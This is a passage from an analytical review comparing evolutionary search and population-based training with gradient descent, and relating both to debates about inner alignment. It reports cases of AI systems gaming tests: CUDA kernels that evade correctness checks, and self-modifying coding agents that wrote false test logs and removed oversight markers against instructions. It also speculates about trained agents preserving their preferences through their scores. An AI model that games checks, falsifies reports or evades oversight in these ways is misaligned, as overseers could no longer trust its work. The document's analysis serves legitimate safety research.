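Zela and colleagues instead looked at how sharply the validation loss curved as the α values changed. When the curve is sharp, replacing the mixture with a few operations can greatly increase the loss. Across 24 architectures from one search space, the correlation between this curvature and test error was 0.87. They therefore stopped the search when the curvature rose quickly, which lowered the average error in all 12 combinations of search space and dataset. However, *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) found no obvious collapse in runs with seven random seeds, and argues that the rule can reject good networks.

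### Scoring images with two classifiers

Jaderberg and colleagues took a precaution against fooling the scorer when they applied population-based training to image generators. Each worker trained a generator, which makes pictures, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real ones. Fitness was the Inception score, which uses a separate, already trained classifier:

score = exp(average over pictures of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))).

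Here p(y|x) is the classifier's probability for each class given picture x, p(y) is the average of these probabilities over all pictures, and KL measures how different the two are. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each picture and the pictures cover many classes.

Jaderberg and colleagues selected workers using a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but reported results mainly from the usual classifier, trained on ImageNet. Selecting with the ImageNet classifier could have favoured workers whose pictures suited that classifier's peculiarities. The population had 45 workers, and the baseline used the same number with a hand-designed learning-rate schedule.

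| Score | Baseline | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, used for selection | 6.39 | 6.80 |
| ImageNet classifier, same generators | 6.45 | 6.89 |
| ImageNet classifier, highest score by any worker at any time | 6.48 | 7.02 |

The improvement was 0.41 on the CIFAR-10 score used for selection and 0.44 on the ImageNet score, so it did not depend on quirks of the CIFAR-10 classifier. Reporting the highest ImageNet score instead would have exaggerated the improvement to 0.54, as the last row shows.

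A second classifier does not protect against faults in the formula. If a generator can make only ten pictures, one convincing example of each CIFAR-10 class, a classifier that is certain about all ten gives it the highest possible score, 10, despite the lack of variety within each class. Copies of training pictures could also score very well. Another classifier would probably give similarly high scores in both cases. Some pictures that fool one classifier also fool others.

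These failures were unlikely in this experiment, because the outer loop could change only two learning rates. The inner loop also trained the generators against a discriminator that was given real pictures, which made them less likely to produce the same few pictures repeatedly. But the second score might not have revealed such a failure if one had occurred. Comparing the generated pictures with the training set and asking people to rate them would have been more independent checks.

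Simple tests are often easier to fool than complex ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes that researchers sent in after a call on mailing lists. In one example, an evolutionary algorithm was used to repair a faulty sorting program, and the test checked whether the program's output was in order. The evolved program returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. The collection shows that such failures happen in practice, but not how often, because researchers sent in the cases that had surprised them.

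### Code that interferes with its own tests

In another anecdote from the same collection, programs were scored by how closely their output matched files of correct answers. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and the rest of the population.

Searches in which language models write the candidates have had similar problems. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) used evolutionary search to speed up 250 operations from KernelBench, a public benchmark. The candidates were CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia graphics processors. Language models wrote new kernels after being shown up to five earlier ones, ordered from slowest to fastest. Fitness was a kernel's speed compared with PyTorch, a standard software library, and only kernels that produced the correct output counted.

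After Sakana AI published the results, an outside user tested the kernels and discovered that some avoided the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation code. The company's statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), says this happened "in a number of cases", while a version of the technical report that acknowledges the flaw says "in a small percentage of cases". Sakana AI then changed the evaluation code to close such loopholes.

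*KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's developers at Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists related problems. Some kernels pass without computing anything because of the way the test reuses memory. Other programs contain a new kernel but never call it, and the scorer wrongly accepts them.

Later in 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues ran a revised search on 200 KernelBench tasks (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speedup was 3.13 times, but fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known faults. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. If the figures are ordinary averages, four fake speedups of about 84 times would be enough to raise the average from 1.49 to 3.13. A median would hardly change, so it is a safer summary when a few scores may be false.

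The faults included tasks whose outputs were very small or hardly varied with the input, so a kernel could pass by producing nearly the same numbers every time. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that tests kernels with several inputs and starting states and measures speed in more than one way. They also used language models to screen kernels for errors before running them. These models were right in 73% to 82% of cases in development, so they could reduce the number of bad kernels but not replace the tests. On the new benchmark, the best speedups were about 2.5 times.

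The original kernels remain in a public archive, and other researchers have to filter it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviews the fastest kernel marked as correct for each of 59 problems. If that kernel exploits the test or only calls PyTorch, the reviewers reject it and check the next fastest.

### An agent that edits its own code

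In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents that could modify themselves. Each agent combined a fixed language model with a program that gave it tools and instructions. In each cycle, an agent read the logs of its test results, proposed an improvement and edited its program to create a new agent. Fitness was the share of programming problems the new agent solved. After 80 cycles, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%.

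Most of this improvement appears genuine. On Polyglot, a benchmark the search had not used, the evolved agent scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the original. An agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%.

Sakana AI's own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, also describes cases of cheating. In some, an agent wrote a false log of its code passing tests that the agent had never run, and later treated the log as real. The developers class this as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. But the false log probably did not raise the agent's benchmark score, which came from separate tests.

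The developers then ran an experiment to reduce such false claims of tool use. They added markers showing when an agent had really used a tool, and wrote a fitness function that relied on these markers to detect false claims. Many agents made changes that addressed the problem. Others removed the markers, although the instructions explicitly forbade this, and one of those agents got a perfect score.

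The developers discovered this by reading the system's record of every code change. They say preventing such cheating will take more work. In the main experiments, agents could not modify the procedure that selected parents, but in this experiment they could evidently edit code that produced the evidence for their scores. Moving the markers somewhere agents could not edit would prevent this exploit.

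### Selection compared with gradient descent

In the DARTS experiments, random search with shared weights, which scores separate architectures instead of a mixture, had a lower test error than DARTS in nine of 12 combinations of search space and dataset. DARTS did better in the other three, all of which included the noise operation. When Zela and colleagues stopped DARTS early, it beat random search in nine of the 12. How the researchers used the score therefore mattered at least as much as whether they used gradients. These results are weak evidence about evolution, because random search involves no mutation or inheritance.

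On the same 200 kernel-writing tasks, the evolutionary search by Lange, Sun and colleagues had much larger reported speedups than Kevin-32B, a language model trained to write kernels by reinforcement learning, which uses gradient descent. The team found that the search's speedups came largely from loopholes in the benchmark. This is weak evidence that selection exploits faulty tests more than gradient descent does, because the two methods used different language models and the comparison does not show how many of Kevin-32B's speedups were fake.

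Gradient-based training produces exploits too. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a reinforcement learning run whose score on a programming benchmark jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Other benchmarks showed no similar improvement, and the developers traced the jump to an exploit. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports many cases that year in which reward hacking by AI models looked deliberate, and says that exploits were becoming more complex.

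Selection and gradient descent differ in which faults they can easily exploit. Ordinary gradient descent needs a differentiable score, so it cannot learn to delete a file of answers. Selection and reinforcement learning can reward that behaviour as soon as one candidate happens to do it. But gradient descent can adjust thousands of pixels together to fool a classifier, while an outer loop that controls two learning rates is unlikely to find the right combination of changes.

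When a language model writes the mutations, gradient descent and selection both contribute to exploits. Gradient descent has already trained the model on a lot of code, so the model may propose an exploit on its first attempt, and selection keeps the exploit if it raises the score. Researchers could measure what selection adds by comparing the proportion of cheating programs after several rounds of evolution with the proportion among independent proposals from the same model.

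## The size of these loops compared with biological evolution

An outer loop can select only from the candidates it tests, so its size limits what it can find. This section compares these loops with natural selection on four measures: the number of candidates, the number of successive generations, the information that selection adds to the genotype, and the amount of computation. Papers rarely report all four, so most of the totals here are rough calculations from published settings.

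### Candidates and generations

Each AmoebaNet search by Real and colleagues lasted a week and trained 20,000 models, which took about 3.8 hours each on average. A child must finish training before it can become a parent, so a typical line of descent had time for only about 44 generations. The search replaced its whole population of 100 about 199 times, but it trained 450 models at once, so most of these replacements overlapped. Each architecture involves 40 choices, and because 5% of children are exact copies, 44 generations allow about 42 single changes.

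In the translation experiment by Jaderberg and colleagues, 32 workers trained for 400,000 steps and could copy another worker every 2,000 steps. Each worker therefore had 200 chances to copy, or 6,400 for the whole population. Workers copied less often than this because copying required a statistically significant difference.

AutoML-Zero tested far more candidates because its programs were tiny. Real and colleagues report speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core. At those speeds, the largest experiments, which ran on 10,000 cores for five days, would have tested between 9 × 10¹² and 4 × 10¹³ programs. The number of full evaluations was lower, since the system reused the scores of duplicates and stopped weak programs early. A third of the cores also worked on tasks with 256 features. On those tasks, performing one matrix multiplication for each of 800 examples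 takes about 50 million multiplications in total, too many for one core to repeat thousands of times a second.

Richard Lenski began a biological experiment of similar size in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh food, where it grows back to about 500 million cells in six or seven generations. The populations have passed 75,000 generations, which implies about 7 × 10¹³ new cells in total. At the normal mutation rate, about one cell in 2,000 carries a new mutation, whereas AutoML-Zero mutated 90% of its programs. One population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 30,000 generations.

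| Loop | Candidates | Successive generations | Most information the genotype can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet, one search | 20,000 networks | About 44 | 98 bits |
| PBT for translation | 32 workers, 6,400 chances to copy | At most 200 | About 800 bits, plus starting values |
| AutoML-Zero, largest runs | About 10¹³ programs | Tens of millions | Roughly 1,000 bits, plus constants |
| Lenski's bacteria | About 7 × 10¹³ cells | Over 75,000 | 9 million bits |
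| Animals, up to humans | Unknown, with perhaps 10¹⁹ insects alive today | About 100 million | 6 billion bits |

The figure of 100 million animal generations is Worden's estimate in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022). At AutoML-Zero's reported speeds, each core would have replaced its population of 100 between 9 million and 43 million times, so those runs came close to animal evolution in number of generations. They were much further behind in population size and genotype size.

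### How many bits selection supplied

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a choice among n such options takes log₂ n bits. An AmoebaNet genotype has 20 operations, each chosen from eight, and specifying them takes 60 bits. Its 20 input connections take another 38, for a total of at most 98 bits.

Gradient descent set everything else, including the 3.2 million weights of the CIFAR-10 version. The 45,000 training labels hold up to 150,000 bits (3.3 each), about 1,500 times as much as the genotype. Labels are a better basis for comparison than weights because the number of weights does not show how much the network learned.

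Choosing the best of 25 models provides at most log₂ 25, or about 4.6, bits of information. Over 19,900 cycles, the choices provide less than 93,000 bits, but most of them concerned lineages that died out. A single line of 44 generations could receive at most about 200 bits, plus 14 from the choice of a winner among 20,000 models. That total would still be enough to specify the whole genotype.

The number of bits that selection specified depends on how rare such good architectures are. If a fraction p of the search space is at least as good as the result, the search supplied log₂(1/p) bits. Random search with 20,000 draws typically finds an architecture in the best 1 in 20,000, which corresponds to about 14 bits. Evolution did better than random search, so it probably supplied between 14 and 98 bits.

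In PBT, each comparison with a random worker only decides whether to copy, so it conveys at most one bit. The total is at most 6,400 bits for the population and 200 for any one lineage. Some of this information selects workers with lucky weights, and the rest shapes the schedule of four hyperparameters.

AutoML-Zero chose the best of ten programs in each generation, which provides up to 3.3 bits of information. Over ten million generations, selection could in theory provide 33 million bits, thousands of times more than a program could hold. Finding an acceptable program takes only 23 bits for the easiest task, where one program in 10⁷ is acceptable, and 40 bits where one in 10¹² is. The main limit was therefore probably the supply of helpful mutations, since selection can't choose an improvement that no mutation has produced.

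### How fast natural selection can add information

Biologists have disagreed for decades about the equivalent limit for living things. In 1961, Motoo Kimura proposed that when selection spreads a type from a fraction p of the population to all of it, the population gains log₂(1/p) bits of information. A type that starts in one of every 1,024 individuals therefore adds ten bits. He concluded that selection can add at most about one bit per generation, if a generation is the time a population takes to double.

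*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that a system with two possible states can hold at most one bit, however rare the successful state was at first. The disagreement is largely about which baseline to measure from. Without selection, a type with frequency p would take over by chance with probability p, so the rarer it was at first, the more surprising its success. Over a very long time, however, mutation would make the two states equally likely, and from that baseline selection can add at most one bit.

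Worden's limit, first published in 1995, is log₂(N/2) bits per generation for a species with N offspring per pair. Four offspring allow one bit and eight allow two. He counts only information expressed in the body or behaviour, such as a narrower range of body weights or a single eye colour. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the nervous system, 100 million generations would add 10 million bits, his approximate upper limit on the information in the design of any animal brain.

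In 1999, David MacKay reached a very different result for species that reproduce sexually. In his model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in each generation and only the fitter half survives. This works as follows:

1. In a random population, fitness has a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the lower half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G good positions.
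2. Recombination mixes the survivors' genomes, so their children again vary widely around the new average.
3. Selection can therefore make a similar gain in the next generation.

A population with a genome of 100 million bits gains thousands of good positions per generation. With mutation alone, the population fills with near copies and gains only about one bit per generation.

The number of good positions gained differs from the number of bits of information gained, though. Raising the average by 0.8 standard deviations makes the genomes only slightly unusual, which after recombination corresponds to about half a bit. These shifts accumulate, so t generations yield about t²/2 bits while the population is still close to random. The rate soon exceeds one bit per generation in a large population, and selection can fix nearly all G positions in a number of generations proportional to √G.

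Worden replies that real fitness is nothing like a sum. A protein's function depends on how its parts fold together, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails. In his example, a new trait needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten steps of four bits, each with a 2% advantage, each step takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. The whole trait then takes about 1,300 generations, at 0.03 bits per generation, and Worden can think of no way for sex to speed this up.

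But he assumes that the steps happen one after another. If each of the ten changes is useful on its own, sexual reproduction lets all ten spread at the same time and combines them in the same individuals, so they could take little more than 130 generations. If each change is useless without the one before, recombination can't save this time. The dispute depends largely on how many useful mutations help independently. Worden's examples show that some mutations depend on others, but they don't show that most do.

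*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) reports that Kimura's link between the cost of selection and the information gained holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They define information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what they would be without it. The gain per generation is at most

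kN × C, where C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g.

Here N is the population size, x_g is the frequency of genotype g, and w_g is its number of offspring relative to the average. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If only half the population reproduces, and each of those individuals has the same number of offspring, C is one bit. A sexual population of 10,000 could then gain up to 20,000 bits per generation.

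Real populations may gain far less information than the limit allows. They can come close to it only when selection on each position is weak, because much of the effect of strong selection is to change the route to an outcome rather than the outcome itself. In the extreme case, where only carriers of one gene variant reproduce and it takes over at once, the gain falls to one bit per unit of C. Hledík and colleagues say that this is why Kimura and Worden, who left out chance, found much stricter limits.

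Selection also has to protect information from mutation. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, a population of 40 individuals had 1,000 positions under weak selection. Each position held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits, at a cost C of only 0.0012 per generation. Populations without recombination kept less information at the same C. Counting only strongly selected positions would therefore miss much of the information evolution has stored. The human genome has a capacity of 6 billion bits but probably contains far less information than that.

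AmoebaNet, PBT and AutoML-Zero all gave each child a single parent, so the limits on asexual evolution apply to them. Real and colleagues tried recombination in preliminary AutoML-Zero experiments, but it did not help, possibly because half of one program seldom works with half of another. Worden objected to additive fitness on similar grounds.

### Energy and recent searches

The best-known energy estimate for an evolutionary search was far too high. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that the Evolved Transformer search would have used 656 megawatt-hours and caused 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. They calculated this from the search's 979 million training steps, assuming that every 300,000 steps took 84 hours on eight graphics processors. The estimate was too high because the search trained small Transformers,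 and 84 hours is the time for a large one.

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson and colleagues, who included the designers of the search, corrected the estimate to 7.5 megawatt-hours and 3.2 tonnes, about 88 times less. The smaller models accounted for a factor of nearly 19, and Google's more efficient chips and data centres for a factor of about five. The corrected energy figure is plausible. At ten hours per 300,000 steps, the search needed about 32,600 chip-hours, so the figure implies an average of 230 watts per chip.

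An AmoebaNet search probably used more energy. Its 450 processors were rated at 235 watts each, so running them at full power for a week would take about 18 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling or other equipment. At a peak speed of about 4.3 trillion operations per second each, they could have done about 10²¹ operations in that week.

Searches published in 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested fewer candidates than AutoML-Zero but used more computation per candidate. They range in size from the 7.2 million small networks budgeted for all of Singh, Lyu and Desell's experiments to the 80 cycles of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Xu and colleagues' population-based training of eight language models took up to 2,880 processor-hours per run. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from a language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. Companies may have run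 larger searches without publishing them.

When a language model writes the mutations, the number of candidates is a weaker guide to how much information the final program contains. Choosing the best of 10,000 independent proposals supplies only about 13 bits. Repeated rounds of selection can supply more, but a program of several hundred lines contains far more information than that, and most of it comes from the language model and the initial program.

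### The cost of rerunning evolution

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence by simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years. A simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second, which gives a total of about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations. A model with realistic electrical behaviour needs about a thousand times more. They concluded that a straightforward simulation would be out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power.

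Cotra's draft report on biological anchors (2020) gives a lower estimate for evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a time, most of them with nervous systems like those of tiny worms, each performing 10,000 operations per second. Even this estimate is about 10²⁰ times the computation in an AmoebaNet search. She used it as one of several hypotheses about the computation needed to train transformative AI, and gave it a weight of 10%.

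Both totals could be too low because they cover only nervous systems. Evolution also needed bodies and an environment in which animals could compete, and simulating these in enough detail might take far more compute than simulating the neurons. A crude environment would need less, but it might reward exploits instead of intelligence.

These totals could also be far too high. Most of the animals they include were not ancestors of humans, and selection acted on disease resistance, digestion and much else besides intelligence. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, use higher mutation rates and stop poor candidates early. A search could also start with a good learning algorithm instead of a nervous system like a worm's. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations from birth to adulthood. Testing 20,000 learners for that long would take 2 × 10²⁸ operations,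 a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹, although nobody knows whether 20,000 would be enough.

Another objection is that Earth may have been lucky. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to estimate how hard it was to evolve, so the same process might fail on almost every similar planet. In that case, repeating Earth's evolution once probably wouldn't produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom discuss evidence against extreme luck, such as the separate evolution of complex behaviour in octopuses and birds. This evidence applies only to steps that evolution repeated, and is of little use for judging earlier steps that may have happened only once.

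## What the experiments say about the analogy between evolution and AI training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treat human evolution as a warning about AI. They argue that a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want something else. In ancestral conditions, the desire for food, sex and status led to reproduction often enough to hide the difference. It became obvious only when technology such as contraception gave people new options.

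In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued more generally that training may produce a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective only has to give good results during training, so it may differ from the one the developers intended and lead to bad behaviour in new situations.

### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that ordinary AI training is more like the learning one brain does in a lifetime than like evolution. Evolution changes genes, which set up a brain's learning process and sources of reward, and each individual's brain then learns from scratch. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour. On this view, modern people are new learners trained from birth in a new environment, rather than a system trained in one environment and then moved to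 another.

In an answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes agrees that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. He adds that some psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, think learning within a lifetime matters less, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to that view.

Pope's title refers to Soares's idea of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's capabilities after which it no longer behaves well. Human abilities made a similar jump when culture began to accumulate. Pope's explanation is that almost everything a person learned was lost at death until culture began to preserve some of it. At two updates per second for 20 years, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. This calculation is crude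 because it counts a brain update and a generation of selection as equal steps, when a large sexually reproducing population can in theory gain thousands of bits per generation.

To get a jump by the same mechanism, Pope says, an AI developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner learner whose own loss function does not mention human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer loop.
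3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer loop.

He compares this to using landmines as hubcaps. He still thinks AI progress could become very fast, for example if AI systems contribute to AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects this to be less abrupt than the change that culture brought.

Critics reply that all three conditions are stronger than necessary. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so a model could end up with the wrong one even if gradient descent sets all its weights and there is no outer loop. A ratio of billions may not be necessary either, if a model can learn quickly while it runs. Language models already do this to some extent, learning from the text in front of them without changing their weights. And an inner learner does not have to run unsupervised if it learns faster than anyone can correct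 it or can make the corrections ineffective. Pope, however, is describing the brain's update rule, not the thinking it produces, so learning from text in this way would be a different mechanism, though it might still be dangerous.

Pope's account of the mechanism can weaken the evidence that evolution provides about AI, but it can't eliminate it. If people had turned out to care mainly about their genetic fitness, that would have been encouraging for AI, so the opposite outcome must be at least slightly discouraging. How discouraging it is depends on how likely it was anyway. Suppose it was 99% likely if learned goals generally drift away from the training objective, and 90% likely if only evolution's indirect method causes this. The outcome then raises the odds of general drift by a factor of just 1.1.

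The analogy also simplifies evolution, in which the favored traits change with the environment. Dark peppered moths had the advantage when soot blackened industrial England, and light ones had it before and after. But most of the automated loops use the same fitness formula throughout. People also still pursue much of what selection led them to want, including sex, food and the care of children.

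### Checking the claims against two-level loops

The table compares some two-level loops with Pope's figures for humans.

| Loop | Inner learning between rounds of selection | Do offspring get the learned weights? | Inner objective | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in Pope's account | About 1.2 billion brain updates | No, but culture passes on some knowledge | Built-in rewards and prediction errors | Descendants |
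| Capture the Flag agents | 1,000 games, or 4.5 million decisions | Yes | Rewards for game events | Winning |
| Image classifiers of 2017 | 25,600 gradient steps | Where layer shapes match | Error on training pictures | Accuracy on validation pictures |
| Population-based training for translation | 2,000 gradient steps | Yes | Training loss | BLEU score |
| Baldwinian search on sine waves | 5 gradient steps per wave | No | Error on ten points | Error on ten other points |

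None of these loops comes close to meeting Pope's second condition. Even the image classifiers took only about 1/47,000 as many steps per round as a human brain makes updates per generation. Gradient descent still set nearly everything in the finished networks, because their genotypes held little information by comparison.

Copying's share of the improvement depends on how it is measured. In the toy example for population-based training, two workers each start with a score of −0.42 and reach 0.90 by step 16. Adding up the changes in their average score, gradient descent accounts for 1.13 points of the rise and copying for 0.19, or 14%. But without copying, both workers would have reached only 0.36, making the rise 41% smaller. Copying contributes more than its direct share because it gives gradient descent a new error to remove. The inner loop (gradient descent) can therefore produce most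 of the improvement directly and still depend heavily on the outer loop (copying).

Inner objectives clearly differed from fitness. In some cases people chose the difference, as with the BLEU score. In others the search favoured it, as when the best reward for worm-eating agents gave far more weight to novelty than to eating. This supports the claim that selection for one thing can favour learners that pursue another, at least when a different reward can make up for the learner's limits.

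But the evolved-reward experiments are evidence only about the gap between reward and fitness. None of them measured whether a trained agent learns to pursue something other than its reward. In ordinary AI training, developers write the reward or loss themselves, and the argument of Yudkowsky, Soares and Hubinger depends largely on what the trained model then learns to pursue.

AutoML-Zero's search on many tasks also evolved backpropagation, a learning algorithm that nobody had written into it. Although restrictions guided the search, the result still makes it more plausible that inner learners can appear. It isn't an example of an inner learner whose goal conflicts with fitness, because the evolved learner's objective was nearly the same as fitness.

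Copying trained weights removes the waste that Pope describes, because each child starts with what its parent learned. In the 2017 image classifiers and the evolved robots, it brought useful gains but no sudden leap. Those experiments were poorly suited to producing a leap because the robots had few learning trials, the classifiers were already near the maximum score, and inheritance was available from the first generation. A better test would run a search without inheritance for many generations, then turn inheritance on and measure any jump in performance for different lengths of lifetime.

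Inherited weights also differ from culture. A child in population-based training inherits everything from one parent, and the weights it replaces are lost, while a person can learn from thousands of others. Copying also does nothing to align the inner objective with fitness. The Capture the Flag agents inherited weights trained on internal rewards and kept training on those rewards. But copying does give the outer loop more control, because it can delete a badly performing network partway through training. Evolution cannot intervene in a brain's learning in this way, so population-based training also fails Pope's third condition.

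### Selecting policies and reinforcing parts of them

Selection copies or deletes a whole policy according to its total score. It favours any policy that scores well, whatever the reason, and keeps everything else about that policy too. Reinforcement learning changes parts of a policy. In its simplest form, after an agent takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the weights change by

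Δθ = ηR∇log π(a|s),

where η is the learning rate and π(a|s) is the probability of that action. A positive reward makes the action more likely, and the change is largest in the weights that most affected its probability. Actions that the agent never tries get no direct reinforcement.

Suppose an agent spins round before every capture, and the spin neither helps nor harms it. Selection copies the spin along with the captures. Reinforcement also strengthens the spin whenever a reward follows, but if the agent sometimes captures without spinning, those captures strengthen not spinning just as much, and the effects tend to cancel. An outer loop can detect that the spin is useless only by comparing agents that spin with similar agents that don't. This is one reason useless changes survived in evolved programs such as Primer.

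The difference matters more for an agent that understands how it is being trained. If selection acts on total scores, such an agent can preserve all its preferences by scoring well, even on tasks it does not care about. If reinforcement acts on its parts, the agent might instead preserve a preference by earning reward only when acting on that preference, even though this lowers its total score. Population-based training applies both pressures, so the agent would have to balance these two strategies. Researchers could test for this by telling agents which games affect copying and which affect gradient updates, then checking whether they behave differently. The agents in the loops above were much too simple for such a test.

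Reinforcement does not guarantee good motives either. If an agent defends its flag only because it expects to be replaced after a loss, rewarding it for defending may strengthen that reasoning as well as the behavior.

Selection can also compare networks that are far apart, whereas gradient descent moves each network from its current position. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) tested population-based training on a function of two variables with four equally good optima. Gradient descent moved the agents towards nearby optima. Copying then moved some of them into other regions, and the population of 100,000 eventually gathered around one of the four optima.

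### When selection follows the gradient

Despite these differences, mutation and selection can approximate gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove this for a single network with weights x and loss U. The procedure has three steps:

1. Add independent random noise ε, with standard deviation σ, to every weight.
2. If the loss does not rise, keep the change.
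3. If the loss rises by ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise restore the old weights. A larger β makes selection stricter.

For tiny mutations, the loss changes by about ε·∇U. Mutations in opposite directions are equally likely, so if the procedure kept them all, the average movement would be zero. It rejects some of the uphill ones, which leaves an average movement per mutation of

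−(βσ²/2)∇U.

This is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of βσ²/2. With β = 100 and σ = 0.01, the learning rate is 0.005. If the procedure rejects every uphill mutation, the average movement still follows the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues also observed the correspondence in simulations with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

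Mutation and selection move a network's weights in the same average direction as gradient training, but much less efficiently. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of a million weights moves the network a distance of about 1,000σ, nearly all of it sideways, and the gain in the useful direction is at most 0.4σ on average. In ordinary training, the randomness comes from the choice of examples, so weights that respond to the same examples move together, whereas mutations change each weight independently.

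The proof also assumes a fixed loss, continuous weights and very small mutations. Whitelam and colleagues state that more complicated schemes, such as those that mutate a network's structure, do not correspond to simple gradient descent. The proof therefore doesn't cover AmoebaNet or AutoML-Zero, where a mutation swaps one operation for another. The assumption of a fixed loss also doesn't hold in real evolution, where fitness changes as other organisms change. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) proposes a more general law for learning and natural selection, based on the Price equation, which biologists use to separate selection from other causes of change.

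None of this settles the dispute with Pope, because his objection is about what the process changes. In a two-level loop, the proof shows at best that selection follows the gradient of fitness with respect to the genotype h. It doesn't show that selecting on h is the same as training the weights.

### How inner learning determines fitness

Borghi and colleagues analyse both levels together. In their model of population-based training, noisy gradient descent lowers the loss L(θ, h), while agents with high fitness F(θ, h) are more likely to spread. They note that a network typically takes about 10,000 training steps for each evolutionary update. If learning is fast enough, the weights settle into a stable distribution μ(θ|h) before selection acts again. The hyperparameters then evolve as if there were no inner loop, but with an effective fitness of

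F̄(h) = log ∫ e^F(θ,h) μ(θ|h) dθ.

How good h is therefore depends on the networks that learning tends to produce with it. If the training noise becomes very small, F̄(h) approaches the fitness of the weights that minimize the loss, and choosing the best h becomes the two-level problem from the start of this subject. Borghi and colleagues prove that the average h moves towards the best value if there is a single best h, the population is large and selection is strong enough.

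The exponential in the formula gives high scores extra weight, so selection favours genotypes with variable results. A genotype whose scores are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s competes as though it always scored m + αs²/2, where α is the strength of selection. With α = 100, the value Borghi and colleagues used in their simple examples, a genotype that averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05 competes as though it scored 0.575, and beats one that always scores 0.50. The networks that scored well by luck lose their advantage as they train further, but by then their hyperparameters have spread. Averaging an agent's scores over time reduces this effect. In an experiment with 500 networks that learned to balance a pole on a cart, averaging over longer periods gave more stable results and faster convergence.

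In another experiment, the inner loop's objective differed from fitness. Fitness was again 1.2 minus the sum of the two squared weights, so it was highest when both weights were zero, but the inner loop trained the weights towards (h₀, h₀), where h₀ was a hyperparameter. If h₀ is 0.3, for example, perfect training gives a fitness of 1.02 instead of the maximum 1.2. The best of the 100 agents were copied every 50 training steps. Median fitness jumped after each round of copying, then fell until the next round as the agents trained, even though their loss kept improving.

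Selection eventually brought h₀ close to zero, where the inner objective and fitness agree. This was possible only because the search space included an unshifted loss. If mutation could not lower h₀ below 0.3, the population would settle there and keep training towards the wrong point. A population can therefore converge to the best available h while its inner objective still differs from fitness.

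The model also assumes that the weights keep no trace of earlier rounds, so inheriting trained weights would make no lasting difference. The lower DeepMind Lab scores without weight copying and the early cuts in learning rate on ImageNet both show that this is not true of real population-based training. The assumption fits animals better, since each generation learns again and selection acts on the results of a lifetime's learning.

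### Researchers and breeders as the outer loop

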